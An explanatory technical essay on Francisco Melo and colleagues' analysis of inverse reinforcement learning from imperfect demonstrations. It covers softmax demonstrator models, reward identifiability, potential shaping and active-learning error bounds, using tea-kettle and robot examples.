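# Francisco S. Melo's analysis of inverse reinforcement learning from imperfect demonstrations

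## Inferring goals from behaviour that contains mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for how desirable each action is in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL starts with the behaviour and tries to infer the reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. The car can merge more safely if it has a model of what the driver already in the lane prefers, and recordings of earlier traffic provide evidence of those preferences.

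The early theory assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but people make mistakes and rarely demonstrate a task in every situation where it might come up. In *Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations*, Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010) described the whole set of reward functions, or possible objectives, that fit a demonstration with errors or missing situations.

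Francisco S. Melo is a full professor at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and a senior researcher at the research institute INESC-ID. According to Instituto Superior Técnico's *Vice-President for Academic Affairs*, he finished his doctorate there in 2007, then spent two years at Carnegie Mellon University, and now heads INESC-ID's group on AI for People and Society. In *About me*, Melo lists his main interests as machine learning and planning for agents that have to interact with other agents, human or artificial. His papers on IRL grew out of the practical problem of how to teach a robot and make no claims about AI alignment.

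Programming a complex robot by hand is laborious, and showing it what to do might be easier. In *A unified framework for imitation-like behaviors* (2007), Melo, Lopes and colleagues used a distinction from biology to describe what a robot should learn from a demonstration. A robot that remembers only the end state and finds its own way there is emulating. "Real" imitation, on their account, means recovering the task behind the whole sequence of actions, and they represent that task as a reward function. In October of that year, Lopes, Melo and Montesano applied the idea to a humanoid robot called Baltazar in *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots*. Both projects needed a method that tolerates partial and imperfect demonstrations, and Ramachandran and Amir had just published one in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

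### A kettle as a decision problem

All of these papers describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision problem (MDP). An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. Transition probabilities P_a(x, y) are the chances of moving from state x to state y after action a. A reward function r(x, a) measures how desirable each action is in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

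Suppose a robot watches someone make tea. The kettle is either cold or hot, and the person can switch it on or pour. Switching on a cold kettle makes it hot, switching on a hot one leaves it hot, and pouring ends the matter. Let a cup made with hot water be worth 10 to this person and a cup made with cold water 2. Switching on is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. (Every transition here is certain. With a faulty switch that worked nine times in ten, the probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.1.)

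A policy π(x, a) gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy here is to heat a cold kettle and pour from a hot one. The Q-function Q(x, a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a in state x and acting optimally from then on. Heating the cold kettle gives no reward now and a reward of 10 one step later, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Pouring from the cold kettle gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, so its Q-value is 2. The state value V(x) is the largest Q-value in the state, which is 9 when the kettle is cold and 10 when it is hot. The advantage A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x) is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

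| Kettle | Action | Reward r | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Switch on | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Cold | Pour | 2 | 2 | −7 |
| Hot | Switch on | 0 | 9 | −1 |
| Hot | Pour | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Pouring cold water is a serious mistake by this person's own lights. Reheating hot water only delays the tea by a step.

The robot sees which action the person takes in which state, but not these numbers. By assumption, it also knows the transition probabilities, which describe how kettles behave. The inverse problem is to infer r from this information.

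### What a flawless demonstration leaves open

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the solutions for the ideal case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their observer knows the complete policy and knows it to be optimal. Optimality then means that in every state the demonstrated action has a Q-value at least as high as any alternative, and each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. For the tea-maker there are two:

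r(cold, switch on) + 0.9 · r(hot, pour) ≥ r(cold, pour)

0.1 · r(hot, pour) ≥ r(hot, switch on)

The second comes from comparing r(hot, pour) with r(hot, switch on) + 0.9 · r(hot, pour), the value of reheating once and pouring afterwards.

Ng and Russell let the reward depend on the state alone, and for that case the constraints have a compact general form. Write R for the column of state rewards, P\* for the transition matrix under the demonstrated policy, P_a for the matrix under action a, and I for the identity matrix. The demonstrated policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

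(P\* − P_a)(I − γP\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every row. The product (I − γP\*)⁻¹R is the column of state values that the demonstrated policy earns. So the condition says that the demonstrated action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The reward of the present state drops out because the agent collects it whatever it does next. And since the observer knows both matrices, nothing unknown remains except R, which enters linearly.

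Many different rewards satisfy these inequalities, which is a problem. If R = 0, both sides are zero and the agent has no reason to prefer any policy, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. The same is true of any constant reward. Multiplying a reward that works by any positive number also gives another that works. Other solutions are less trivial. The tea-maker's policy would also be optimal for someone with no interest in tea who enjoys switching on cold kettles (reward 1), dislikes switching on hot ones (−1) and is indifferent to pouring. Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example in which the expert keeps returning to one state. From there, the next step leads back to the same state with probability 0.4, or to either of two others with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any one of these three states would explain the behaviour.

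Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which a linear program can find. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add a ceiling on the reward, since otherwise the separation can grow without limit, and an optional penalty for rewards that are not sparse. These are sensible ways to get a single answer, but the analyst chooses the ceiling and the penalty, and they contain no information about the demonstrator.

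### The softmax demonstrator

Mistakes can make the inequalities misleading. Suppose the tea-maker usually pours from the hot kettle but sometimes absent-mindedly switches it on again. After even one such slip, an observer who takes every action to be optimal must conclude that the two actions are equally good. The second inequality above then becomes an equation, and the tea-maker's preference for pouring is lost. A slip at the cold kettle would have the same effect on the inequality for that case.

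Ramachandran and Amir replaced the inequalities with probabilities. In their model a demonstrator whose reward function is r takes action a in state x with probability

π(x, a) = exp(ηQ(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(ηQ(x, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in x, and Q is the optimal Q-function for r. This is the softmax model. Ramachandran and Amir write α for the parameter. Melo and his co-authors write η and call it the confidence parameter, because it expresses how far the learner trusts the demonstrator to choose well. In the 2007 robot papers it is a setting that the user supplies.

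With η = 0, the tea-maker chooses at random. With η = 1, a person with a hot kettle pours about 73 per cent of the time and reheats it 27 per cent, but a person with a cold kettle pours less than once in a thousand times. At η = 5, even the pointless reheating falls below one per cent, and as η grows without limit, the probability of a mistake approaches zero. The probability of one action divided by that of another is exp(η × the difference in their Q-values), so a mistake becomes less likely the further its Q-value falls below that of the best action.

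The main reason for adopting the model is that someone who wants tea and sometimes makes mistakes is still more likely to choose the better action, especially when more is at stake. Ramachandran and Amir reason that because the expert aims to maximise reward, the likelihood of an action should rise with its Q-value. They then choose the exponential form because it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". They base this argument on plausibility and convenience, not on measurements of how people err. Oddly, the formula's Q-values assume perfect action from the next step onward, so the modelled tea-maker makes mistakes but never allows for later ones.

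Given this model, the learner uses Bayes' theorem to infer the reward. It starts with a prior distribution over reward functions. For each candidate reward, it multiplies the softmax probabilities of all the observed state-action pairs to get the likelihood of the demonstration, then weights the prior by that likelihood. The result is a distribution over rewards, from which the learner can report the mean or the most probable reward. The older approach is a special case of this one. Ramachandran and Amir show that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a particular prior that favours rewards near zero.

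Mistakes can even help under this model. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a demonstrator who sometimes takes inferior actions reveals how the actions rank, while a perfect demonstrator reveals only which one is best. The robot could tell from the action frequencies at η = 1 that cold tea is much worse than a short delay.

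The benefit depends on setting η correctly, because a change in η can be offset by a change in the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward and halving η leaves each probability unchanged. Lopes and colleagues note that rescaling the reward alone changes the likelihood, even though it doesn't affect the optimal policy. A user who sets η too high will therefore mistake a careless demonstrator for one who cares little about the outcome.

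### Random mistakes, missing states and systematic errors

The softmax model assumes that mistakes are random and that worse mistakes are less likely. Some apparent mistakes may arise because the learner misidentifies the demonstrator's action. Baltazar had to identify each human action from its visible effects, and Lopes and colleagues accepted that it would sometimes get the action wrong. As long as such errors are scattered, more data helps to average them out.

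Demonstrations that leave out some states pose a different problem. If the robot only ever enters the kitchen when the kettle is already hot, it sees only pouring and can infer that the person would rather pour than reheat. It learns nothing about what the person wants when the kettle is cold. Such gaps are normal, since Lopes and colleagues consider it impractical to specify a complete policy in problems with more than a few dozen states. They distinguish the resulting uncertainty, which further observation in the neglected states removes, from the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, which persists even when the observer knows the policy perfectly. To reduce the uncertainty, they designed a learner that asks the demonstrator about the states where its own estimate of the policy is most spread out.

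Systematic errors do not follow the demonstrator's reward in the way the formula requires. Suppose the tea-maker wrongly believes that water goes cold within seconds, and so reheats a hot kettle four times out of five. The person's objective has not changed, and reheating is still the worse action by one unit. But under the softmax model, an action taken four times as often as another must have a Q-value about 1.39/η higher, so the learner will infer that this person likes reheating water. A longer demonstration only increases the learner's confidence in this mistaken conclusion.

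Ramachandran and Amir's model applies only to an expert who is trying to maximise reward and whose policy stays fixed over time. The first assumption rules out some random behaviour. Their example is an agent exploring by an epsilon-greedy rule, which usually takes the best action but occasionally picks one however bad it is. Such a tea-maker would pour cold water far more often than the softmax formula allows. The second assumption excludes anyone who tires or gets better with practice.

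The practical effect of a breach of the model depends on its size, and Ramachandran and Amir's simulations give a first indication of that effect. They generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and had two kinds of imperfect agent act in them. One had learned by trial and error and stopped short of the optimal policy. The other planned only a limited number of steps ahead, which made its errors systematic, since it misjudged the same situations in the same way each time. With both agents, the Bayesian method came substantially closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the policies computed from its reward estimates lost less value. But both agents were designed to be nearly competent. The learner had come reasonably close to the optimum, and the planner looked almost as far ahead as the problem required. The deluded tea-maker, whose usual action at the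 hot kettle is the wrong one, is a much harder case.

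## The 2010 proof: which rewards fit a demonstration

Melo and colleagues first work out which Q-functions fit a demonstration, then convert those Q-functions into rewards. This is easier than looking for rewards directly, because a reward in one state can influence choices many steps earlier. A demonstrator's choice in a state depends only on the Q-values in that state, so the learner can take the states one at a time.

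The conversion relies on the Bellman equation, by which the Q-value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ Σ_y P_a(x, y) V(y)

The sum averages over the possible next states y. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with r and has to find Q, which takes repeated computation because V(y) is itself the largest Q-value in y. Going the other way takes one subtraction:

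r(x, a) = Q(x, a) − γ Σ_y P_a(x, y) V(y)

This is the inverse Bellman equation. For the tea-maker, switching on a cold kettle has a Q-value of 9 and leads to a hot kettle worth 10, so the equation correctly gives a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one, so a learner that has found every fitting Q-function has also found every fitting reward.

### Ties and the all-zero reward

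When several actions tie for best, an optimal policy in the usual sense can choose among them in any proportions. Melo and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the optimal policy chooses each of the best actions with equal probability. Melo and Lopes later defined a greedy policy the same way in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The softmax demonstrator approaches this optimal policy as η grows, because it always gives equal probabilities to actions with equal Q-values.

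Under this definition, an action the demonstrator never takes must be worse than the ones they do take. Someone who always pours from a hot kettle must find pouring strictly better than reheating, or they would reheat half the time. The all-zero reward makes every action equally good, so it now fits only a demonstrator who chooses uniformly at random everywhere, whereas in the original problem it fit any demonstration. But the definition also assumes that people choose evenly among equally good actions. A person who doesn't care which of two mugs they use may still reach for the same one every morning, and the learner will wrongly infer that they prefer it.

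### Solving for the advantages

Suppose the learner knows the demonstrator's softmax policy in state x, mistakes included. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

ln π(x, a) = ηQ(x, a) − ln Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum in the denominator, which is the same for every action in the state. The most probable action has the largest Q-value, V(x), so its log-probability is ηV(x) − ln Z(x). Subtracting the second expression from the first removes the unknown Z(x):

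A(x, a) = [ln π(x, a) − max ln π(x, ·)] / η

The policy and η together fix every advantage in state x but leave V(x) free. Adding 5 to all the Q-values in the state raises V(x) by 5 and leaves the action probabilities unchanged, which is essentially the paper's Lemma 2. This is also why the softmax can be written with advantages in place of Q-values, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) does.

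The learner can infer less from an optimal policy. The demonstrated actions have an advantage of zero, and the others have negative advantages, which can be any size. In a state the demonstration leaves out, every Q-value is unconstrained.

| What the learner knows about a state with m actions, k of them best | What this fixes | Free quantities |
|---|---|---|
| The softmax policy and η | Every advantage | 1 |
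| The optimal policy | Which advantages are zero and which are negative | 1 + m − k |
| Nothing | Nothing | m |

If a task has ten states, with three actions in each and a single best action per state, the reward function consists of 30 numbers. The softmax policy leaves ten of them free, while the optimal policy leaves all 30 free, as having no demonstration would, except that 20 of them must be negative advantages.

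So a demonstrator who makes mistakes of a known kind narrows the solution set far more than a perfect demonstrator does. Lopes, Melo and Montesano had already observed that mistakes reveal how the actions rank. Here that ranking and the sizes of the gaps between actions remove 20 of the 30 free quantities.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that for any number of candidate rewards, there are problems with one state and two actions in which the softmax policy identifies the true reward and the perfect policy carries no information about it. For example, if the first action is always better, but by an amount that varies between candidates, a perfect demonstrator behaves identically under all of them. Chan and colleagues also simulated demonstrators in 20 random MDPs with 64 candidate rewards each. With 30 observed steps and η = 10, inference from a softmax demonstrator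 was more accurate than inference from a perfect one. Extreme settings often made inference less accurate, since a demonstrator who acts almost at random reveals little in 30 steps. In these comparisons, the learner knew what kind of mistakes the demonstrator made and to what degree.

If η is unknown but the same in every state, it adds only one free quantity to the problem, the overall scale of the gaps.

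A learner can also use mistakes without the softmax model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines an optimal demonstrator with others who lose at most a known amount of value. If a weaker demonstrator takes an action that the optimal one avoids, the known loss limits how much worse that action can be. The optimal policy alone sets no such limit. The limit doesn't apply to actions that nobody takes.

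### From advantages to rewards

A Q-value is the sum of a state value and an advantage. Substituting V(x) + A(x, a) into the inverse Bellman equation gives the general solution:

r(x, a) = V(x) − γ Σ_y P_a(x, y) V(y) + A(x, a)

The learner infers A to the extent that the demonstration determines it, and can choose any number for V in each state. Every choice of V gives a reward that fits the demonstration.

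Suppose someone in a warm room, state x, stays there 70 per cent of the time, leaves by the front door 20 per cent of the time and leaves by the back door 10 per cent of the time. Both doors lead outside, to state y. With η = 2, the advantage of the front door is (ln 0.2 − ln 0.7) / 2 = −0.626, and that of the back door is −0.973. With η = 1, both would be twice as large. Let γ be 0.9 and V(x) be 0, and compare two choices for the value of being outside:

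| Action | Leads to | Advantage | Reward if V(y) = 0 | Reward if V(y) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Front door | y | −0.626 | −0.626 | 8.374 |
| Back door | y | −0.973 | −0.973 | 8.027 |

In the first case, the person mildly dislikes using the doors. In the second, they greatly enjoy using the doors but hate being outside. Staying is still the best action, because leaving by the front door gives a reward of 8.374 now and 0.9 × (−10) = −9 afterwards, for a total of −0.626. The two people behave identically, even in how often they make mistakes, so an observer could never tell them apart by watching them in this room.

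The terms containing V amount to potential shaping. Over a whole sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, they contribute

[V(x₀) − γV(x₁)] + γ[V(x₁) − γV(x₂)] + …

Each later value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except V(x₀). The shaping therefore adds the same amount to every course of action from a given starting point and doesn't change how they rank. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had shown in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such additions preserve the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, positive rescaling is the only other change guaranteed to preserve it.

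Melo and colleagues state the same fact in terms of what the learner can infer. When the learner knows the softmax policy and η, the solution set consists of one reward and all its shaped versions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to rewards that also depend on the next state, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a similar result for a related model that replaces V with a smoothed maximum. For an optimal demonstrator, Poiani and colleagues use a formula with the same form as the 2010 formula, with an advantage term and a shaping term, and credit it to Metelli and colleagues (2021).

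### How the solution set relates to the older one

The 2010 solution set for an optimal policy looks smaller than the one Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, because it requires the demonstrated actions to be strictly better than the rest. Theorem 3 of the 2010 paper shows that the older set is the closure of the newer one, which means it consists of the newer set's members and every point they can approach as closely as one likes.

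If the tea-maker's rewards are all halved repeatedly, each reward function in the resulting sequence still makes the demonstrated actions strictly best, so it belongs to the 2010 set. The sequence approaches the all-zero reward function, which is not in the set. The closure adds this limit and all the others like it, where one or more of the gaps between actions is zero.

The strict definition thus removes only the boundary of the old set, which helps in practice because optimisation methods tend to return solutions there. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, warn that a linear-programming solver given only the optimality constraints may return a reward that cannot separate the demonstrators' behaviour from worse behaviour. But a reward one-billionth the size of the true one also passes the strict test, as do the shaped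 rewards, so nearly all of the original ambiguity remains for an optimal demonstrator. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes the same strict condition for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the demonstrated policy is the only optimal one if all the undemonstrated actions have negative advantages.

### Maximum likelihood without a search

Most IRL methods search for a reward by repeatedly guessing one, solving the MDP for it, comparing the resulting behaviour with the demonstration and adjusting the guess. Arora and Doshi note that solving the MDP takes most of the time in each round. Melo and colleagues' formula makes this search unnecessary when the reward can take any value for each state and action.

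The learner counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each state and uses these frequencies as π. In ten observations in the warm room, the demonstrator might stay seven times, leave by the front door twice and leave by the back door once. The frequencies are then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which give the advantages in the table above. For any choice of V, the formula gives a reward whose softmax policy matches the frequencies exactly. No other policy gives the observed actions a higher probability, so the reward is a closed-form maximum-likelihood solution.

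It also solves a problem that others had posed differently. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the likelihood approach with policy matching, which minimises the squared difference between the learner's policy and the observed one. The two criteria penalise mismatches differently, but an exact match is the best possible result under both.

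In a small sample, however, some actions may never appear. If the ten observations contain eight stays, two exits by the front door and none by the back, the back door's frequency is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The likelihood keeps rising as the back door gets worse, so no finite reward maximizes it. A common remedy is to add a small number to each count, but the result depends on that number, and the data can't show which number is right. With η = 2, adding 1 gives the back door an advantage of −1.10, while adding 0.1 gives −2.20.

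States with no observations require a similar decision. Ratia and colleagues assume that the demonstrator would act at random there. In the 2010 formula, equal probabilities give every action an advantage of zero, so this assumption treats the person as having no preference among the actions when their preferences are actually unknown. Leaving the state's Q-values free is more accurate, though less useful for a robot that has to act there.

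### The reward that only imitates

The simplest choice is V = 0 in every state, which removes the shaping terms and leaves r(x, a) = A(x, a). The best action in each state then has zero reward, and every other action has a negative reward whose size depends on how rarely the demonstrator took it. This reward fits the demonstration perfectly, and the learner can compute it without the transition probabilities.

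This reward would also fit the demonstration under any other transition probabilities. Since no action has a positive reward, the highest possible total is zero, and the demonstrated best actions achieve it whichever states they lead to. All the state values are therefore zero, so the Q-values equal the advantages. A softmax demonstrator with this reward then repeats the original policy, including its mistakes.

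That is a serious defect in a method for learning what someone wants. Suppose the kettle breaks and no longer heats the water. The real tea-maker would settle for a cup of cold tea worth 2. A robot with the reward r = A would get 0 for switching on the broken kettle and −7 for pouring, so it would keep flicking the switch forever. Melo and Lopes write that a learner using IRL infers the purpose behind the observed actions rather than just "mimicking" them, but a learner with r = A can only mimic.

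Outside knowledge can supply better values than V = 0. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a condition from van der Laan and colleagues (2026) under which the reward is unique: the learner knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Setting V = 0 assumes that the demonstrator's own best policy is such a policy, which is rarely plausible. In the tea example, the condition is met if the robot knows that the tea-maker gets no reward from switching on a kettle, hot or cold. The behaviour gives reheating a hot kettle an advantage of −1, and the kettle stays hot, so V(hot) − 0.9 · V(hot) − 1 must equal zero, and V(hot) is 10. The zero reward for switching on a cold kettle then gives V(cold) = 9. Since nothing follows the pouring, the remaining rewards are 2 for a cold cup and 10 for a hot one, which are the true numbers.

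### Where the derivation stops

The analysis covers problems with finitely many states and actions. The learner must know η to scale the advantages correctly, and it must know the transition probabilities unless it chooses a trivial V.

The reward must also be allowed to depend on the action. Many applications use a reward that depends only on the state, as Ng and Russell did in their compact formula, but there may be no such reward that fits a softmax demonstrator. For example, the person in the warm room uses the front door twice as often as the back. Both doors lead outside, so under a state-only reward they would have equal Q-values and the person would use them equally often. In general, a state-only reward has to satisfy one equation for each action beyond the first in every state, and there are usually more equations than reward values to adjust.

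Allowing an arbitrary reward for each state and action avoids this difficulty, but then every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability has a reward that fits it perfectly. This includes the deluded tea-maker's policy, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the softmax model is correct.

The same freedom stops the learner from generalising between states, because nothing in the model connects the advantages at a hot kettle with those at a cold one. The usual remedy is to restrict the rewards. As Arora and Doshi describe, many methods build the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the temperature of the tea and the time spent waiting. The same weights apply in every state, so the learner can use evidence from one state in all the others. In 2013, Melo and Lopes instead gave the learner a finite list of candidate rewards. Each candidate implies a policy for the whole problem,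 so a single observed action can count against a candidate in every state.

Their 2013 model of mistakes is also cruder, with one probability for all the best actions in a state and another for all the rest. It would treat the front and back doors as equally bad, losing the ranking that gives the 2010 analysis its extra information. The finite list lets the learner generalise, but the list has to contain something close to the person's real objective. Otherwise, the learner's errors will also extend to states where it has never watched the person act.

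## How much demonstrator error the learner can tolerate

How much error the learner can tolerate depends on whether it needs only the best action in each state or the reward values themselves. In the 2010 formula, the learner treats the demonstrator's most frequent action in a state as the best one, so mistakes don't change the inferred policy as long as the right action remains the most frequent. With two actions, almost half of the observations can be wrong. With six actions and mistakes spread evenly over the other five, the right action remains the most frequent until five in six observations are wrong. If every mistake is the same wrong action, the limit is again one half.

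These limits assume plenty of data. At η = 1, the tea-maker pours from a hot kettle 73 per cent of the time. In ten observations, there is about a one in ten chance that the tea-maker will reheat at least as often as pour. In 50 observations, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

### Reward values need more data

The sizes of the advantages are more fragile, because the formula takes the logarithm of each frequency. In the warm room, with η = 2, estimating the back door's probability as 0.05 instead of 0.10 shifts that door's advantage by (ln 2)/2 = 0.347. Estimating the probability of staying as 0.65 instead of 0.70 shifts the advantages of both doors by only 0.037. Both estimates are wrong by 0.05. (These figures come from applying the formula, not from an experiment.)

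So the learner has the most trouble valuing rare actions, which under the softmax model are the worst ones. Even after 100 observations in the room, the estimate of the back door's advantage, whose true value is −0.973, has a standard error of about 0.17. Halving that error takes 400 observations. With only ten observations, there is a 35 per cent chance that the person never uses the back door, in which case the formula takes the logarithm of zero.

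A robot that repeats the task in the same surroundings needs only the best actions, so it can ignore these errors. They matter when the best action is no longer available or has different consequences, and the robot has to weigh the alternatives.

The simulation in the 2010 paper is too small to measure how sensitive the learner is to demonstrator error. Melo and colleagues report a single run with four states, 20 samples and η = 2. If the samples were spread evenly, each state would get five, and an action with a probability of 0.10 in a given state would have a 59 per cent chance of not appearing in that state's samples.

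### A robot that misreads actions

Lopes and colleagues had tested a related method on the robot Baltazar in 2007. The robot faced two slots, each of which could hold a large ball, a small ball, a box or nothing. Baltazar had to drop boxes into a container, tap small balls off the table and touch large balls, which a helper then took away. It had six actions, since it could grasp, tap or touch on either side. There were 17 states, one for each of the 16 arrangements of objects and one for failed actions.

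In one 2007 test, the demonstration left out the arrangement with a large ball on the right and nothing on the left, and showed the wrong action, grasping, for two large balls. The robot still learned to touch a ball in both cases. Under the 2010 formula, with unrestricted rewards, it would have had no preference in the missing arrangement and would have grasped in the other. In the 2007 test, the reward depended only on the state, so demonstrations in other arrangements also counted as evidence about these two.

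Lopes and colleagues then varied how often the robot misread an action and ran 100 trials at each error rate. Each trial had 45 observations, enough to show the optimal policy three times. When the robot misread up to 15 per cent of the actions, about 1 per cent of the actions in its learned policy were wrong.

A simple count would do worse. Suppose a learner saw each state three times and chose the most frequent reading, breaking ties at random. If 15 per cent of readings were wrong and the errors fell evenly on the other five actions, it would choose wrongly about 4.5 per cent of the time. The links between states may account for some of the difference. Some of it probably also arises because certain arrangements had two right answers, since the robot could deal with either object first.

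When Baltazar watched a real demonstrator, it misread 10 to 15 per cent of the actions, which is within the range it tolerated in the trials. Lopes and colleagues attribute the misreadings to a change of viewpoint, because the robot had learned to recognise actions by watching its own arm and now saw someone else's from outside. Such an error may recur whenever the same movement does. If the robot always mistakes a certain tap for a touch, repeating the demonstration will not correct the error.

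### Choosing which states to ask about

The 2009 method of Lopes and colleagues asks about the states where the learner is least sure of the policy. They illustrate it with a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1, on which the demonstrator always moves towards a point near 0.15. The initial demonstration covered only the three positions at each end. The learner then asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, roughly halving the remaining range each time. It assumed an η of 500, so it expected the demonstrator to make almost no mistakes.

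Lopes and colleagues then compared these questions with random sampling on two grids, averaging 50 trials on each. On a 15 × 15 grid where the learner lacked only the position of the goal, it reached the same policy error with about a third of the samples when it asked these questions. On a 10 × 10 grid where each cell could have any reward between 0 and 1, the questions had no apparent advantage. They attributed this to the lack of generalisation between states. When only the goal is unknown, each answer narrows down its position and therefore the best move in every other cell, but with unrestricted rewards it hardly matters which cell the learner asks about first.

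The 2009 rule can also waste questions on states where the learner already knows the best action and is unsure only how often the demonstrator takes it. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) give an example in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one state, one action is worth either 5 or 7 and another is worth 1, so the best action is obvious. In a second state, each of two actions is worth 2 or 3, and the learner can't tell which is better. Bajgar and colleagues calculate that the rule asks about the first state.

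The criticism is right in general, but the example doesn't fit the rule that Lopes and colleagues used. Bajgar and colleagues set η to 2, so the demonstrator takes the better action in the obvious state with probability either 0.9997 or 0.99999. The 2009 method sorts probabilities into intervals. Unless there were thousands of intervals, these two would fall into the same one, so the rule would assign no uncertainty to that state and select the other state for a query. An example with smaller differences in worth, and so less extreme probabilities, would make the point better.

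Bajgar and colleagues also found a case where good questions help even though the rewards are unrelated. They used 10 × 10 grids in which every cell had its own random reward, but the robot could start from only two cells. Their method weights each state by how often the robot would visit it. By the fiftieth question, it had found a policy as good as the optimal one. Without the weighting, it did no better than an earlier rule. The improvement came from ignoring cells the robot would rarely enter, which doesn't require generalisation between states.

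### The 2013 error bound

In 2013, Melo and Lopes worked out how many questions a learner needs when some of the answers are wrong. Their algorithm, generalised binary search for IRL (GBS-IRL), works from a finite list of candidate rewards. H is the set of policies that these rewards imply.

The learner gives each policy in H a probability and usually asks about the state where the probable policies disagree most. After the answer, it multiplies the probability of each policy that agrees with the answer by ĝ and that of every other policy by b̂, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here ĝ and b̂ are the probabilities that the learner assumes for a right answer and for any particular wrong one. The true probabilities are g and b. After t questions, the probability that the learner's leading policy is wrong is at most

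|H| (1 − λ)^t,

where

λ = ε · min{(1 − c\*)/2, 1/4}

and ε is the smallest value in any state of

(ĝ − b̂)(g/ĝ − b/b̂).

A larger λ means faster learning. ε depends on how reliable the answers are, while c\* depends on how well the available questions can separate the candidates. For each action, a candidate policy scores +1 in each state where it prescribes that action and −1 in every other state. The states are then weighted to make the highest average score of any candidate as low as possible. c\* is the largest of these minimized scores across all actions.

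Suppose the kettle has a thermometer, and the robot must learn the temperature at which the tea-maker starts to prefer pouring to heating. There are 500 candidate temperatures. Under every candidate, the tea-maker heats ice-cold water and pours boiling water, so putting half the weight on each of those two states gives every candidate an average of zero. Therefore c\* is at most 0, and the minimum in the formula is 1/4, as it is whenever c\* is at most 1/2. Adding one candidate under which the tea-maker pours at any temperature would raise c\* to 1. λ would then be zero, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

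The theorem makes several other assumptions:

- The true policy is in H, and every candidate has exactly one best action in each state.
- The learner can get from any state to any other through a chain of states in which at most one candidate changes its best action at each step. The thermometer example satisfies this, because raising the temperature passes one candidate's threshold at a time. A list containing every possible policy does not.
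- The assumed error rate b̂ is higher than the true error rate in every state.

With two actions, g = 1 − b. Let b̂ be 0.2, so that ĝ is 0.8, and allow a 5 per cent chance of failure. If the tea-maker answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time, ε = 0.6 × (0.9/0.8 − 0.1/0.2) = 0.375 and λ is about 0.094. Melo and Lopes show that (1/λ) ln(|H|/0.05) questions are enough for this chance of failure, which here comes to 99. With other true error rates, the same calculation gives:

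| True error rate b | Assumed error rate b̂ | Questions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 66 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 99 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 197 |
| 0.19 | 0.20 | 983 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | No guarantee |

If the tea-maker never made a mistake, nine questions would be enough, since each could halve the list. The number of candidates matters much less than the error rate, because the number of questions depends only on the logarithm of the list's length. Doubling the list to 1,000 candidates raises the number of questions from 99 to 106.

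Strangely, the guarantee disappears when the learner knows the error rate exactly, because g/ĝ and b/b̂ then both equal 1 and ε is zero. For a true rate of 0.10, the bound is tightest when the learner assumes 0.25, in which case 93 questions suffice.

This is a limit of the proof, not evidence that knowing the exact error rate hurts the learner. Melo and Lopes follow the odds against the true policy and show that their average falls with each question, but when the assumed rate is exact, the average stays the same. The odds still fall in most runs, but a few runs with an unusual number of mistakes keep the average up. Underestimating the error rate is more dangerous because the learner then rules out candidates too quickly, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

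### How the algorithm performed

This bound does not cover Melo and Lopes's simulations, because they gave the learner the exact error rate, 0.1. Many of their problems also had several best actions in a state. For such problems, they propose a more cautious version of the algorithm that tries to find at least one best action in each state.

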